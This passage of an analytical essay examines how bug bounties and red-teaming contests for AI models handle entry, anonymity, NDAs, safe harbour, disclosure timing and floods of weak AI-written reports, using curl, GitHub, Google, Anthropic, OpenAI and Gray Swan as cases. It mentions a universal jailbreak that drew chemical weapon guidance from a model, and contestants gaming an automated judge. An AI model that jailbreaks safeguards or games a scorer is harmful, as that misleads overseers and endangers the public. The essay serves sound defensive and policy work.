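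Gray Swan could test these rules against each other, since it already randomises the names and order of the models for each participant. It could assign half of the hunters to equal pay per break and half to extra pay for rare successes, with a separate pool for each group. But a small number of hunters produce most of the results. If 50 hunters produce 88% of them, the test would in effect compare 25 people with 25 others, and one exceptional hunter could decide the outcome. It would help to match hunters by past results before assigning them, and to repeat the test over several contests.

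## Choosing who may enter, and under what name

A few hunters make most of the successful attacks, so entry rules matter mainly because they determine whether those people can take part. The organiser decides whom to admit, how much to ask about them and what they may say afterwards. Anonymity comes up in all three decisions, and the word can mean that the public does not know the hunter's name, that even the organiser does not know it, that hunters do not know whose model they are attacking, or that the organiser keeps the finding secret. An organiser can choose each of these separately.

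### Hiding the hunter, the model or the finding

A hunter can compete under a username while the organiser knows who they are. The organiser loses little by allowing this, because it can still pay, question or ban the hunter. Usernames make entry easier for people whose employers would object. They may also bring in more reports about hateful or weapons-related outputs, since few people want their name attached to those.

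Anonymity has larger effects when hunters are also unknown to the organiser. Suppose a hunter found a jailbreak while breaking a company's terms of use, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will close an account worth $3,000 to them if they report it under their own name. Reporting anonymously avoids an expected loss of $300, which is more than the $250 that OpenAI's safety programme recently paid for a typical finding.

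An organiser cannot ban anonymous participants, or easily stop one person from registering repeatedly. Staff may also be unable to ask them for missing details, which matters for AI flaws that appear only now and then. Fully anonymous reporting therefore works best for flaws that staff can reproduce from the report alone.

Longpre and colleagues studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies coordinate repairs. Researchers also told Longpre's team that the rules on anonymity and publication were often unclear.

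Hiding a model's maker mainly affects how honestly hunters test it. When Gray Swan hid its models' names, hunters could not easily single out a company they disliked or spare one they hoped to work for. They also could not begin with attacks already known to work on a particular model, which probably favoured attacks that work on many models. But specialists cannot use what they know about one company's safeguards, and nobody can enter for the fame of beating a particular model. Experienced hunters may guess the maker from a model's style anyway.

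Keeping the finding secret makes it safer to report a dangerous method, but discourages hunters who want public credit. It also makes the organiser harder to hold to account, because outsiders cannot check whether it fixed the flaw.

It is uncertain how much any of this changes what people report. The Mannheim experiments varied pay, and Gray Swan's published contests did not compare named hunters with anonymous ones, so neither measured how anonymity affects AI flaw reports. An arena could measure this effect by asking a random half of new entrants to verify their names at registration and the other half only when they win money.

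### Why cash prizes need names

Paying people usually means finding out who they are. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, written for a contest in which people submitted test questions, the organisers cannot pay teams that are under sanctions or on US terrorist lists. Entrants must be over 18, and winners are responsible for their own taxes. Paying people to find flaws raises the same problems, since an organiser cannot check a username against a sanctions list or an age limit.

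A platform can solve part of the problem by holding the hunter's legal name and bank details while the organiser sees only a username. Hunters who also distrust the platform usually have to give up the reward to stay anonymous.

A lasting username gives an organiser much of what a real name would, especially if a public ranking shows the user's record. Suppose a hunter expects to earn another $5,000 under an established username and could fake a result worth $500. If the organiser bans cheats, faking loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 9%. Someone with a new username has almost nothing to lose, so organisers have reason to check newcomers more carefully.

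A high ranking is evidence of a hunter's skill but reveals little about their intentions. It may be enough for choosing entrants to a contest in a simulated office, where a successful attack harms nobody. But if success means obtaining detailed instructions for a biological weapon, organizers need to know more than an entrant's ranking, because a highly ranked hunter could misuse or sell the instructions.

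### Applying to Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies choose who may be paid to attack their biology safeguards. Hunters can apply to Anthropic at any time and, if accepted, receive an invitation through HackerOne. They must open their testing account with an email alias from HackerOne, which should help Anthropic match the account's activity to an accepted hunter. Anthropic then gives them free access to a version of its latest model with the live safeguards, for authorised testing only.

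Every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or models, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share or publish the data that participants submit.

OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a continuous private programme in July 2026. Applicants give their name, affiliation and relevant experience, and need an existing ChatGPT account. Those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. The NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

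NDAs like these take away part of a hunter's reward. If publishing a universal jailbreak would bring a hunter $10,000 worth of work and recognition, a secret $35,000 bounty is worth about as much to them as a $25,000 bounty that allows publication. If the company rejects a submission, the hunter may get neither money nor credit. Commenters on the forum Hacker News raised this objection to OpenAI's biology bounty, and one wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments are not enough to estimate how many capable people stay away.

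Anthropic is more open about other kinds of flaw. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that for ordinary security vulnerabilities, the company asks researchers only to coordinate the timing of publication. In 2026 it also opened an unpaid channel for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use that channel without signing an NDA. They can also publish after agreeing the timing, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

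Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. Safety may also be a reason, because a company can block a jailbreak after publication but nobody can withdraw published details of a biological threat. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weaker one for never disclosing the method.

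### Gray Swan's public and private arenas

Gray Swan lets the public attack models that have their safeguards in place. According to Kahn, it also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted people who have signed NDAs sometimes attack models without those safeguards. Entry rules are therefore stricter where a participant could do more damage. Strong performers in the public arena can be invited to work on real testing engagements, so they can prove their skill before anyone asks about their background.

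Credentials are a poor guide to who is good at breaking models. The best performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that even an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. A program that asks applicants for their affiliation and experience could easily overlook such people.

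Suppose 1,000 people apply to a private programme that has room for 100, and 20 of them could find a universal jailbreak. Choosing at random would admit two of the 20 on average. If selecting by credentials tripled a capable applicant's chance of getting in, the company would admit six and turn away 14. Selecting by results in an open contest should admit more of them, because the contest measures something close to the task. But the company also has to keep out people who would misuse what they find, and contest results do little to identify them.

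The community around Gray Swan's open arena grew to about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its online chat server. Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep people engaged. Gray Swan now offers training certificates that participants can show to others, and beginners' challenges between major contests. These help newcomers without requiring the company to lower its standards for the private arenas.

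### What hunters want and fear

The most detailed evidence on bug hunters' preferences comes from software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their participation. They drew up 54 factors from the answers and asked another 159 hunters to rate the importance of each. They also interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

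Instead of averaging the ratings, they looked at how often hunters rated one factor above another. They gave each factor a score, π, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor *j* to factor *k* is

π*ⱼ* ÷ (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

Scores are comparable only within the same group of factors. These are the results that bear most on entry and secrecy:

| Group | Factor | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
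| Choosing a programme | Scope | 1 of 15 | 0.156 |
| | Rewards | 2 | 0.120 |
| | Legal safe harbour | 5 | 0.098 |
| | Permission to publish | joint 11 | 0.027 |
| Challenges | Slow or missing replies | 1 of 16 | 0.130 |
| | Disappointing decisions on reports | 2 | 0.120 |
| | Limits on publication, including NDAs | 14 | 0.041 |
| | Legal threats | 15 | 0.028 |
| Benefits | Money | 1 of 10 | 0.191 |
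| | Learning | 2 | 0.170 |
| | Legal safe harbour | 4 | 0.118 |
| | Reputation | 9 | 0.048 |

The formula gives an 80% chance that a hunter values money above reputation, and an 82% chance that they find slow replies a bigger problem than legal threats. It gives only a 55% chance that rewards matter more to them than safe harbour, a promise not to sue, when they choose a programme. An organiser that cannot afford higher bounties could therefore still attract hunters by offering safe harbour and answering reports promptly.

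Hunters value legal protection highly but rate legal threats as a minor problem, probably because they avoid programmes where they might face them. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees called bounties without safe harbour risky, and six said they would not consider one. Yet only four of the 56 people in the first survey thought to list safe harbour as a reason for choosing a programme. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters notice it mainly when it is missing.

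Reputation may also matter more to hunters than its rank implies. Nine interviewees said that organisers did not take hunters without a reputation seriously, and five said that theirs helped them get invitations to private programmes. Hunters rated those invitations fourth among 13 platform features. They may value reputation points mainly for the credibility and invitations they bring.

The findings on publication are the most useful for judging NDAs. Hunters cared little whether a programme let them publish, but they rated access to other people's published reports as the third most useful platform feature, and 18 interviewees learned from such reports. A single company therefore loses few hunters by requiring an NDA, but if every company requires one, newcomers have much less to learn from. Private AI programmes could therefore contribute to a shortage of skilled hunters, even if each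 has a sensible reason for its NDA.

The survey has limits as a guide to AI. Anonymity was not among its 54 factors. The researchers used Twitter to contact 586 people who had published a bug report, and most of the 159 respondents probably came from this group, so people who prefer to stay hidden were unlikely to be included. The survey also missed hunters driven away altogether by legal threats. Publicity may matter more to people who break AI models, many of whom already post their jailbreaks without being paid.

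### Safe harbour

A safe harbour gives hunters some protection before they know whether they will find anything. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies should promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one).

Suspension was the more immediate danger. The researchers knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening new accounts was hard because the company blocked the artist's payment cards and email addresses. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's unrelated work.

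Fear of such penalties could change which flaws people look for. Some colleagues told the researchers that they chose milder topics, or shared results only with close contacts, because they did not know how a company would react. The researchers acknowledge that these conversations left out people who had been too worried to begin. The conversations illustrate how this fear affects research but do not measure how common it is.

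Under the proposed legal promise, the company would treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law, make no claim under copyright law against hunters for bypassing its technical protections, and waive any terms of use that forbid the testing. If someone else sued a hunter, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The promise would not prevent criminal prosecution, which matters for outputs that are illegal to produce, such as some kinds of image.

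One objection is that anyone misusing a model could claim to be doing research. This objection is fairly weak for lawsuits, because a court could examine afterwards whether the person had followed the rules, so the claim alone would not protect a criminal. It is stronger for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly, and a researcher testing how a model answers questions about weapons may look exactly like an attacker.

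The 2024 proposal offers two ways round this. Universities or non-profit bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse involving the access keys they hand out. Alternatively, companies could suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal and reinstate genuine researchers. Advance approval is safer for dangerous subjects but helps people with institutional connections most. Relying on appeals keeps entry open but leaves suspended researchers without access while they wait.

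Anthropic's free testing access seems to give accepted participants much of the protection of a technical safe harbour, because the company has authorised their attacks in advance. Anyone else who tries the same attack has to rely on the general rules.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, though it left some doubt about which activities were covered. At the time, Anthropic and Meta still reserved sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith, which considerably weakens a safe harbour. By February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

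HackerOne then wrote a standard promise that any of its customers could adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced in January (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that sign up agree to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls.

HackerOne says a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. Its older safe harbour for software is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement of the AI version named no adopters. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI version.

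A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy did not necessarily cover all AI research. Someone testing whether a model gives racist answers, for instance, may not be looking for a security flaw.

Counting policies can also overstate progress. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether each developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. A company could meet that test by publishing a policy that protects hardly anyone. Hunters need to know whether the policy covers the flaw they are looking for, who judges their good faith and whether they will keep their account.

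### How long findings should stay secret

Few people argue that bounty hunters should publish a powerful jailbreak immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more openness, but they accept that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the company blocked it, and they would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They object to NDAs that never expire and that forbid even a general description of the work after the company has fixed the flaw.

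Secrecy about resolved jailbreaks is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. Publishing a method should no longer help anyone attack a fully repaired model, and if it would, users and governments have an interest in knowing that the repair is incomplete. The best argument for secrecy is that the method may still work on other companies' models. Those companies would then need to hear about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the current NDAs let a bounty hunter tell them.

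The dispute therefore depends largely on how completely a company can repair a jailbreak. Google considers such repairs long-term work, which would justify longer secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right about different methods, so a single period of secrecy is unlikely to suit every flaw.

Secrecy also protects people less as time passes. If attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding an unrepaired jailbreak, they have a 52% chance of finding it within three years, even if the original hunter never discloses it. Security researchers usually agree to keep a flaw confidential for a fixed period instead, often 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to repair the flaw, which a permanent NDA does not.

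A company can also leave a flaw in place by ignoring the report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) at the address its bounty rules gave for problems with its models. His report included screenshots of very harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that he had received only an automated reply.

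This is one side's account, and SpaceXAI may have repaired the flaw without replying, but neither an outsider nor a hunter in that position can tell. Barton-Cooper made the lack of response public without describing the jailbreak method. Somebody angrier or less careful could have posted the method to force a repair. One software hunter told Akgul and colleagues in an interview that exploiting bugs became more attractive when programmes were frustrating to deal with.

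Companies may have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could help someone prove negligence. There is no evidence here that this motivated SpaceXAI, where staff may simply have missed the email. Many smaller companies offer nowhere to send a report. Piao and colleagues found that only 64% of the 264 AI vendors they examined had any disclosure channel, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

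Google's product feedback channel accepts reports of harmful answers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it badly suited to serious jailbreaks. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the jailbreak method. Google may learn that one answer was bad without learning how to reproduce it across many requests.

Shared reporting would make a hunter less dependent on any one company. FLARE-AI, a system built by Longpre and colleagues, lets people use one form to send a report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Twelve existing systems required between four and about 20 answers, whereas FLARE-AI requires six, with further questions only where relevant. Hunters can stay anonymous, or download the finished report and send it themselves.

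The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. The consultation should make the form more useful to companies, but it does not oblige them to respond to reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would check hunters' identities, grade their reports, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and let hunters publish under their own names after an agreed period. The companies would fund the bounties. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so he knows the present arrangements well but has a stake in changing them.

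Such a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an obvious target for theft. More people would also know about each jailbreak before it was fixed. But a company could no longer suppress a report by ignoring it, because its competitors and the government would have the same information. The clearinghouse could also check hunters' legal names but give companies only their usernames, which would protect hunters who fear losing their accounts.

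## Handling a flood of weak reports

An organiser that lets anyone take part has to read whatever they send. For the sender, a report is worth submitting when

*p* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is now the chance that the organiser accepts the report, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of writing it. With a $1,000 reward, a report that takes $100 worth of time needs a 10% chance of acceptance. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $1, a 0.1% chance is enough, and someone who knows nothing about the product can break even by sending reports almost at random.

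The organiser pays to review invalid reports as well as valid ones. Suppose senders spend a total of $1,000 on 1,000 reports, and the organiser spends $50 to triage each one. If ten reports are valid, the organiser spends $50,000 on triage, or $5,000 per valid finding, before it pays any bounty.

Weak reports were common long before AI could write them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites the platforms' own figures, which show that 34.5% of submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015 were invalid, as were 54% of those on HackerOne before it introduced filters. Some hunters forwarded the output of automated scanners, which raise many false alarms.

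### Who should do the checking

Laszka and his coauthors explain the flood of weak reports with a model in which a hunter finds possible flaws, only some of them real, and can check each one before reporting it. The organiser pays for valid reports and doesn't penalise invalid ones. Checking takes time and earns the hunter nothing, so the hunter leaves all the checking to the organiser.

Leaving the organiser to check reports is wasteful if the hunter could check them more cheaply. Suppose 20% of a hunter's discoveries are real and triage costs the organiser $50 per report. A hunter who checks each discovery first, and drops it if it is false, saves the organiser $50 four times out of five, or $40 on average. Checking first therefore saves money overall whenever it costs the hunter less than $40. Charging the hunter $50 for each invalid report would make checking worthwhile for the hunter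 too.

The researchers compared a charge of this kind with two rules that HackerOne already offered. One admits only hunters whose share of valid reports exceeds a threshold, and the other limits how many reports each hunter can send in a given period. They worked out how much each rule could improve the organiser's net benefit:

| Rule | All hunters good at checking | Hunters of mixed ability |
|---|---|---|
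| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The best threshold in the first column was 74% accuracy. A hunter with 100 discoveries, 20 of them real, has to check about 91 to reach it. This is reasonable for hunters who check quickly, but some in the mixed group took eight times as long, and a uniform standard either wastes their time or drives them out. A charge lets each hunter stop checking when another hour of their time is worth more than the money it would save. The limit on reports was the easiest to get wrong. If it was too strict, hunters searched less, and if it was too loose, it had no effect.

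These percentages depend on values the researchers chose, such as a valid report being worth ten times the cost of triage, so the ranking of the rules matters more than the exact figures. None of the rules helped when the bounty was low, because hunters who had to check their work for little money stopped searching. The model also assumes that the organiser can collect the charge and that a hunter with a bad record cannot return under another name.

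### curl before and after its bounty

The best records of a flood come from curl, a free data-transfer program with around thirty billion installations. It opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops*, lead developer Stenberg (2025) wrote that the bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. But the share of valid reports had fallen sharply, and about a fifth of submissions in 2025 were "AI slop", poor reports evidently written by AI.

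Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only one report in twenty was valid, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours on triage for every vulnerability it confirmed. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

In January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The team closed the bounty at the end of the month. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the closure "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

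The table combines several of Stenberg's counts. The first row comes from a post under his username, bagder, in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs that were not vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% | 20% |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | 5% | not published |
| 2026, mostly without a bounty | more than one a day by May | 15–16% | about 43% |

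Fewer reports arrived in February, after curl had stopped paying for them. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, suspected that some senders had not yet found the new address. Slop arrived there too. In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying, and the number of reports rose to about double the 2025 rate. Yet Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was "not a problem anymore". Almost every report showed signs of AI help, and most were very good.

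Ending the bounty may have discouraged the least careful senders, but better AI tools probably explain more of the change. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from 27 other open-source projects said they were seeing the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time.

If triage still took 1.5 to 12 hours a report, the team's work per confirmed vulnerability fell by about two thirds, to 10–80 hours, but its weekly total rose from 3–24 hours to 10–84 hours. In practice, convincing reports probably take longer to assess than obvious nonsense. In July 2026, the team refused vulnerability reports from everyone except customers with paid support contracts so that its members could rest.

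### False, trivial and duplicate reports

By 2026, most of the reports that curl rejected were no longer false, and more than four in ten described real bugs that did not affect security. Stenberg complains about AI tools that try odd combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, even though no real application would use curl that way. Over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity.

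AI tools also produce more duplicates, since many people run similar models on the same code. Even before these tools, duplicates outnumbered valid reports in Google's bounty and on Bugcrowd, according to Laszka, Zhao and colleagues in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. A hunter who sends a duplicate may have done excellent work, so rules that penalise false reports should not apply to duplicates.

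A programme can also receive reports of more real flaws than its engineers can fix, and better filters would not solve that problem. HackerOne gave this overload as the reason when the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, paused its payments in spring 2026. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, then stopped paying hunters because its money had come from that fund, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

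curl has tried to share the work instead. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. Hunters can also see what others have already reported, which should reduce duplicates. Stenberg accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

### GitHub and Google

GitHub was facing a growing queue of reports to its own bounty, and split the programme in two on 27 July 2026. GitHub (2026) said it wanted to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports", but published neither the number of reports nor the share that were valid. The invitation-only scheme pays much more than the public one:

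| Severity | Public | Invitation-only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Hunters qualify for the higher rates with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The public scheme also has a reputation threshold, and people below it can send up to four reports while they build a record.

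GitHub's public bug bounty payments are at most half of what they were before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Lower payments alone do little to stop careless reports. If a report costs $1 to write, halving a $1,000 reward only raises the chance of success needed to break even from 0.1% to 0.2%. The cut affects skilled hunters far more, which is presumably why GitHub kept high rewards for those it already trusts.

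The entry rules inadvertently give newcomers a reason to delay reporting a critical flaw. A newcomer who reports one receives $10,000, at least $20,000 less than an invited hunter would get. They could instead report seven minor flaws first, collect $1,750 and an invitation, and then report the critical one at the higher rate. GitHub would have to deal with seven minor reports while the critical flaw stayed open.

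Google tried requiring stronger evidence before it stopped accepting reports. In March 2026 it began to require more proof for some projects in its open-source software bounty, such as a reproduction of the flaw in Google's own testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Some AI-written reports had contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, and others had described real bugs with little effect on security.

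This was evidently not enough. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, for which it had paid up to $31,337. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google gave no figures, so outsiders cannot compare its flood of reports with curl's. It still accepts reports about its software supply chain and has promised an update in early 2027.

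Google suggested that bug hunters try its other bounties, including one for AI products, or its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. The first suggestion may only move the weak reports to other programs. The second addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws, but AI models have no close equivalent because an outsider cannot retrain a company's model and submit the result.

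### What each filter costs

A refundable deposit makes careless reports expensive without charging hunters who are right. If the sender loses a deposit *D* on rejection, submitting pays when

*p* × *R* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*

or when *p* exceeds (*c* + *D*) ÷ (*R* + *D*). With a $1,000 reward and a writing cost of $1, a $20 deposit raises the break-even chance from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The table compares this with other rules and shows what each costs a careful hunter whose report has a 90% chance of acceptance.

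| Rule | Break-even chance | Average cost to the careful hunter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.1% | nothing |
| Reward cut to $500 | 0.2% | $450 |
| Four reports per account, $10 to open one | 0.35% | up to $2.50 |
| Proof that takes $20 of extra work | 2.1% | $20 |
| $20 deposit | 2.1% | $2 |
| $50 deposit | 4.9% | $5 |

Deposits look effective here, but bounty programmes have not adopted them for practical reasons. Schechter's 2002 proposal for rising rewards would have made testers pay for processing their reports, but Laszka and colleagues object that this would keep many hunters away. Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. A $20 deposit would also be a greater burden in some countries than in others. Organisers that keep the deposits profit from rejecting reports, so they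 would do better to give the money to charity.

Deposits would be particularly unfair to hunters who report AI flaws that appear only now and then, because staff may fail to reproduce the flaw and an honest hunter would then lose the money. An organiser could return the deposit for duplicates and for any report that includes complete records of the hunter's attempts, and keep it only when the hunter had clearly not checked.

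**Requiring proof** burdens careful hunters more than a deposit does, but it saves the organiser work because staff can run a demonstration instead of reading pages of argument. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee used the company's AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, and sent a report that included everything needed to reproduce it. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. Google now prefers short reports with a demonstration for its Android and Chrome bounties, because AI has made long write-ups "effortless", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

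A demonstration shows that something happens but not that it matters, so requiring one does little to filter out trivial reports. Stenberg also asks for an opening paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and its consequences in a few sentences. Someone who cannot write that paragraph probably does not understand the flaw. For AI flaws, the equivalent requirements would be the exact model version, a log of every attempt and a short account of who could be harmed.

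**Reputation thresholds and limits on submissions** seem to have reduced invalid reports at HackerOne, which credited them with a fall from 54% to around 25%. However, there was no comparison group, and programmes that adopted the rules may have changed in other ways. Stenberg found that people who can open a new account the following week don't worry about losing reputation points. curl also tried making reporters declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. A limit on new accounts works better than a penalty because it applies before the sender has done anything wrong, but it holds back productive hunters if it applies to them as well.

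Paying for report quality, as OpenAI does with its multiplier, improves valid reports but adds no penalty for sending invalid ones. Deducting money from a person's later bounties for each invalid report is closer to the charge in Laszka's model, but it has no effect on someone who never earns a bounty.

**Paying nothing** removes *R*, but reporters can still seek credit for finding a flaw. One person who reported a bug to curl wanted it listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The bug could be triggered only by a web address that the internet's naming system does not allow, and curl's team considered it harmless in practice. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the catalogue, and the team had to explain its decision three times before MITRE agreed in June 2026.

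curl still receives valuable reports, and its October 2026 release repaired 22 vulnerabilities. But an unpaid programme depends partly on hunters whom someone else pays, like the Anthropic employee. A company whose AI model few outsiders have a professional reason to test may not be so lucky.

Clear rules are a cheaper filter than any of these, though the evidence for them is thin. Laszka, Zhao and their coauthors collected the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes in January 2016. After allowing for bounty size, programme age and the popularity of the company's website, they found that programmes with a clause on duplicates had resolved about 47 more bugs than those without one, and programmes with a clause on publication about 60 more. Programmes with longer rules had also resolved more bugs, but not after the researchers accounted for individual clauses.

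This analysis covered only 54 programmes, and a company that takes its bounty seriously probably both writes fuller rules and fixes more bugs. The study counted resolved bugs, not invalid reports, so it does not show that clear rules prevent invalid reports. It does suggest that organisers can explain how they treat duplicates without driving bug hunters away.

### The excellent newcomer

The main objection to barriers is that they may keep out an unknown person with an excellent finding. This matters in practice because most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, and productive newcomers accounted for part of Google's gain when it raised its rewards.

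A barrier's value depends on what the excluded reports contain. Turning away 1,000 reports from unknown people saves $50,000 at $50 each, but the barrier loses money if even one of those reports would have described a flaw worth $100,000 to the organiser. The organiser cannot easily discover this mistake because it never sees the reports it turned away, but it could check by letting a random 5% of newcomers skip the barrier and comparing what they send.

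A small allowance for newcomers largely meets the objection. With four attempts, as on GitHub, someone whose reports each have a 50% chance of acceptance has a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 0.4% for someone whose reports each have a 0.1% chance. The allowance helps people who find unusual flaws less, because staff are more likely to misjudge those flaws.

Filtering on the report itself, for example by requiring proof, is fairer to newcomers than filtering on the sender's record. This approach also suits AI models, because people without a technical background are sometimes very good at finding flaws in them. Invitation-only programmes receive few weak reports but need an open route in, such as Gray Swan's public arena.

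### Does automatic scoring solve the problem?

Contests on AI models can receive far more entries than people could read. Triaging the 67,634 submissions to Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest by hand, at $50 each, would have cost $3.4 million, compared with a prize pool of $40,000. Only about 13% of those submissions succeeded, a share close to curl's, but failures cost very little when software judges them.

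Scoring software makes mistakes, and these matter most when valid entries are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 entries are valid, and a scorer accepts 90% of valid entries and 2% of invalid ones, which comes to nine valid entries and about 20 invalid ones. If staff check only those 29 by hand, triage costs around $160 per valid finding, compared with $5,000 if they check all 1,000. But if the organiser pays $1,000 for every accepted entry, it spends about $20,000 on invalid ones, so the scorer is very useful for choosing which entries staff should read but poor at deciding whom to pay.

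Hunters will also look for the scorer's mistakes. When software alone scores entries, *p* becomes the chance that the scorer accepts an entry, whether or not the flaw is real. If each reworded version of a worthless entry has an independent 2% chance of acceptance, submitting 35 versions gives an even chance that at least one is accepted. The participant who got credit for "French" by having an agent repeat "week-end" found a weakness in the judge rather than the agent. Limits on submissions are therefore useful even when reading an entry costs almost nothing.

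Scorers should be most reliable where they can check an event, such as whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, and will probably be worse at judging how serious or new a flaw is. curl's experience with AI scanners is consistent with this, although these tools search for flaws instead of scoring those that other people report. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the security team accepted one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team later reviewed 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and four were not faults, so the scanner usually found a real fault but misjudged its importance.

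In a contest that pays for each success, automatic scoring therefore replaces many false reports with many real but repetitive ones. People must still decide which findings are worth repairing, though they can do this for a sample. In the spring 2025 contest, checking five successes from each of the 161 cash winners would have cost about $40,000 at $50 per check, nearly a quarter of the prize money. Random checks also discourage cheating. If 20 of a hunter's 100 accepted entries exploit the scorer, checking ten at random has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. The organiser could then review the rest before paying.

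## Keeping rewards from helping attackers

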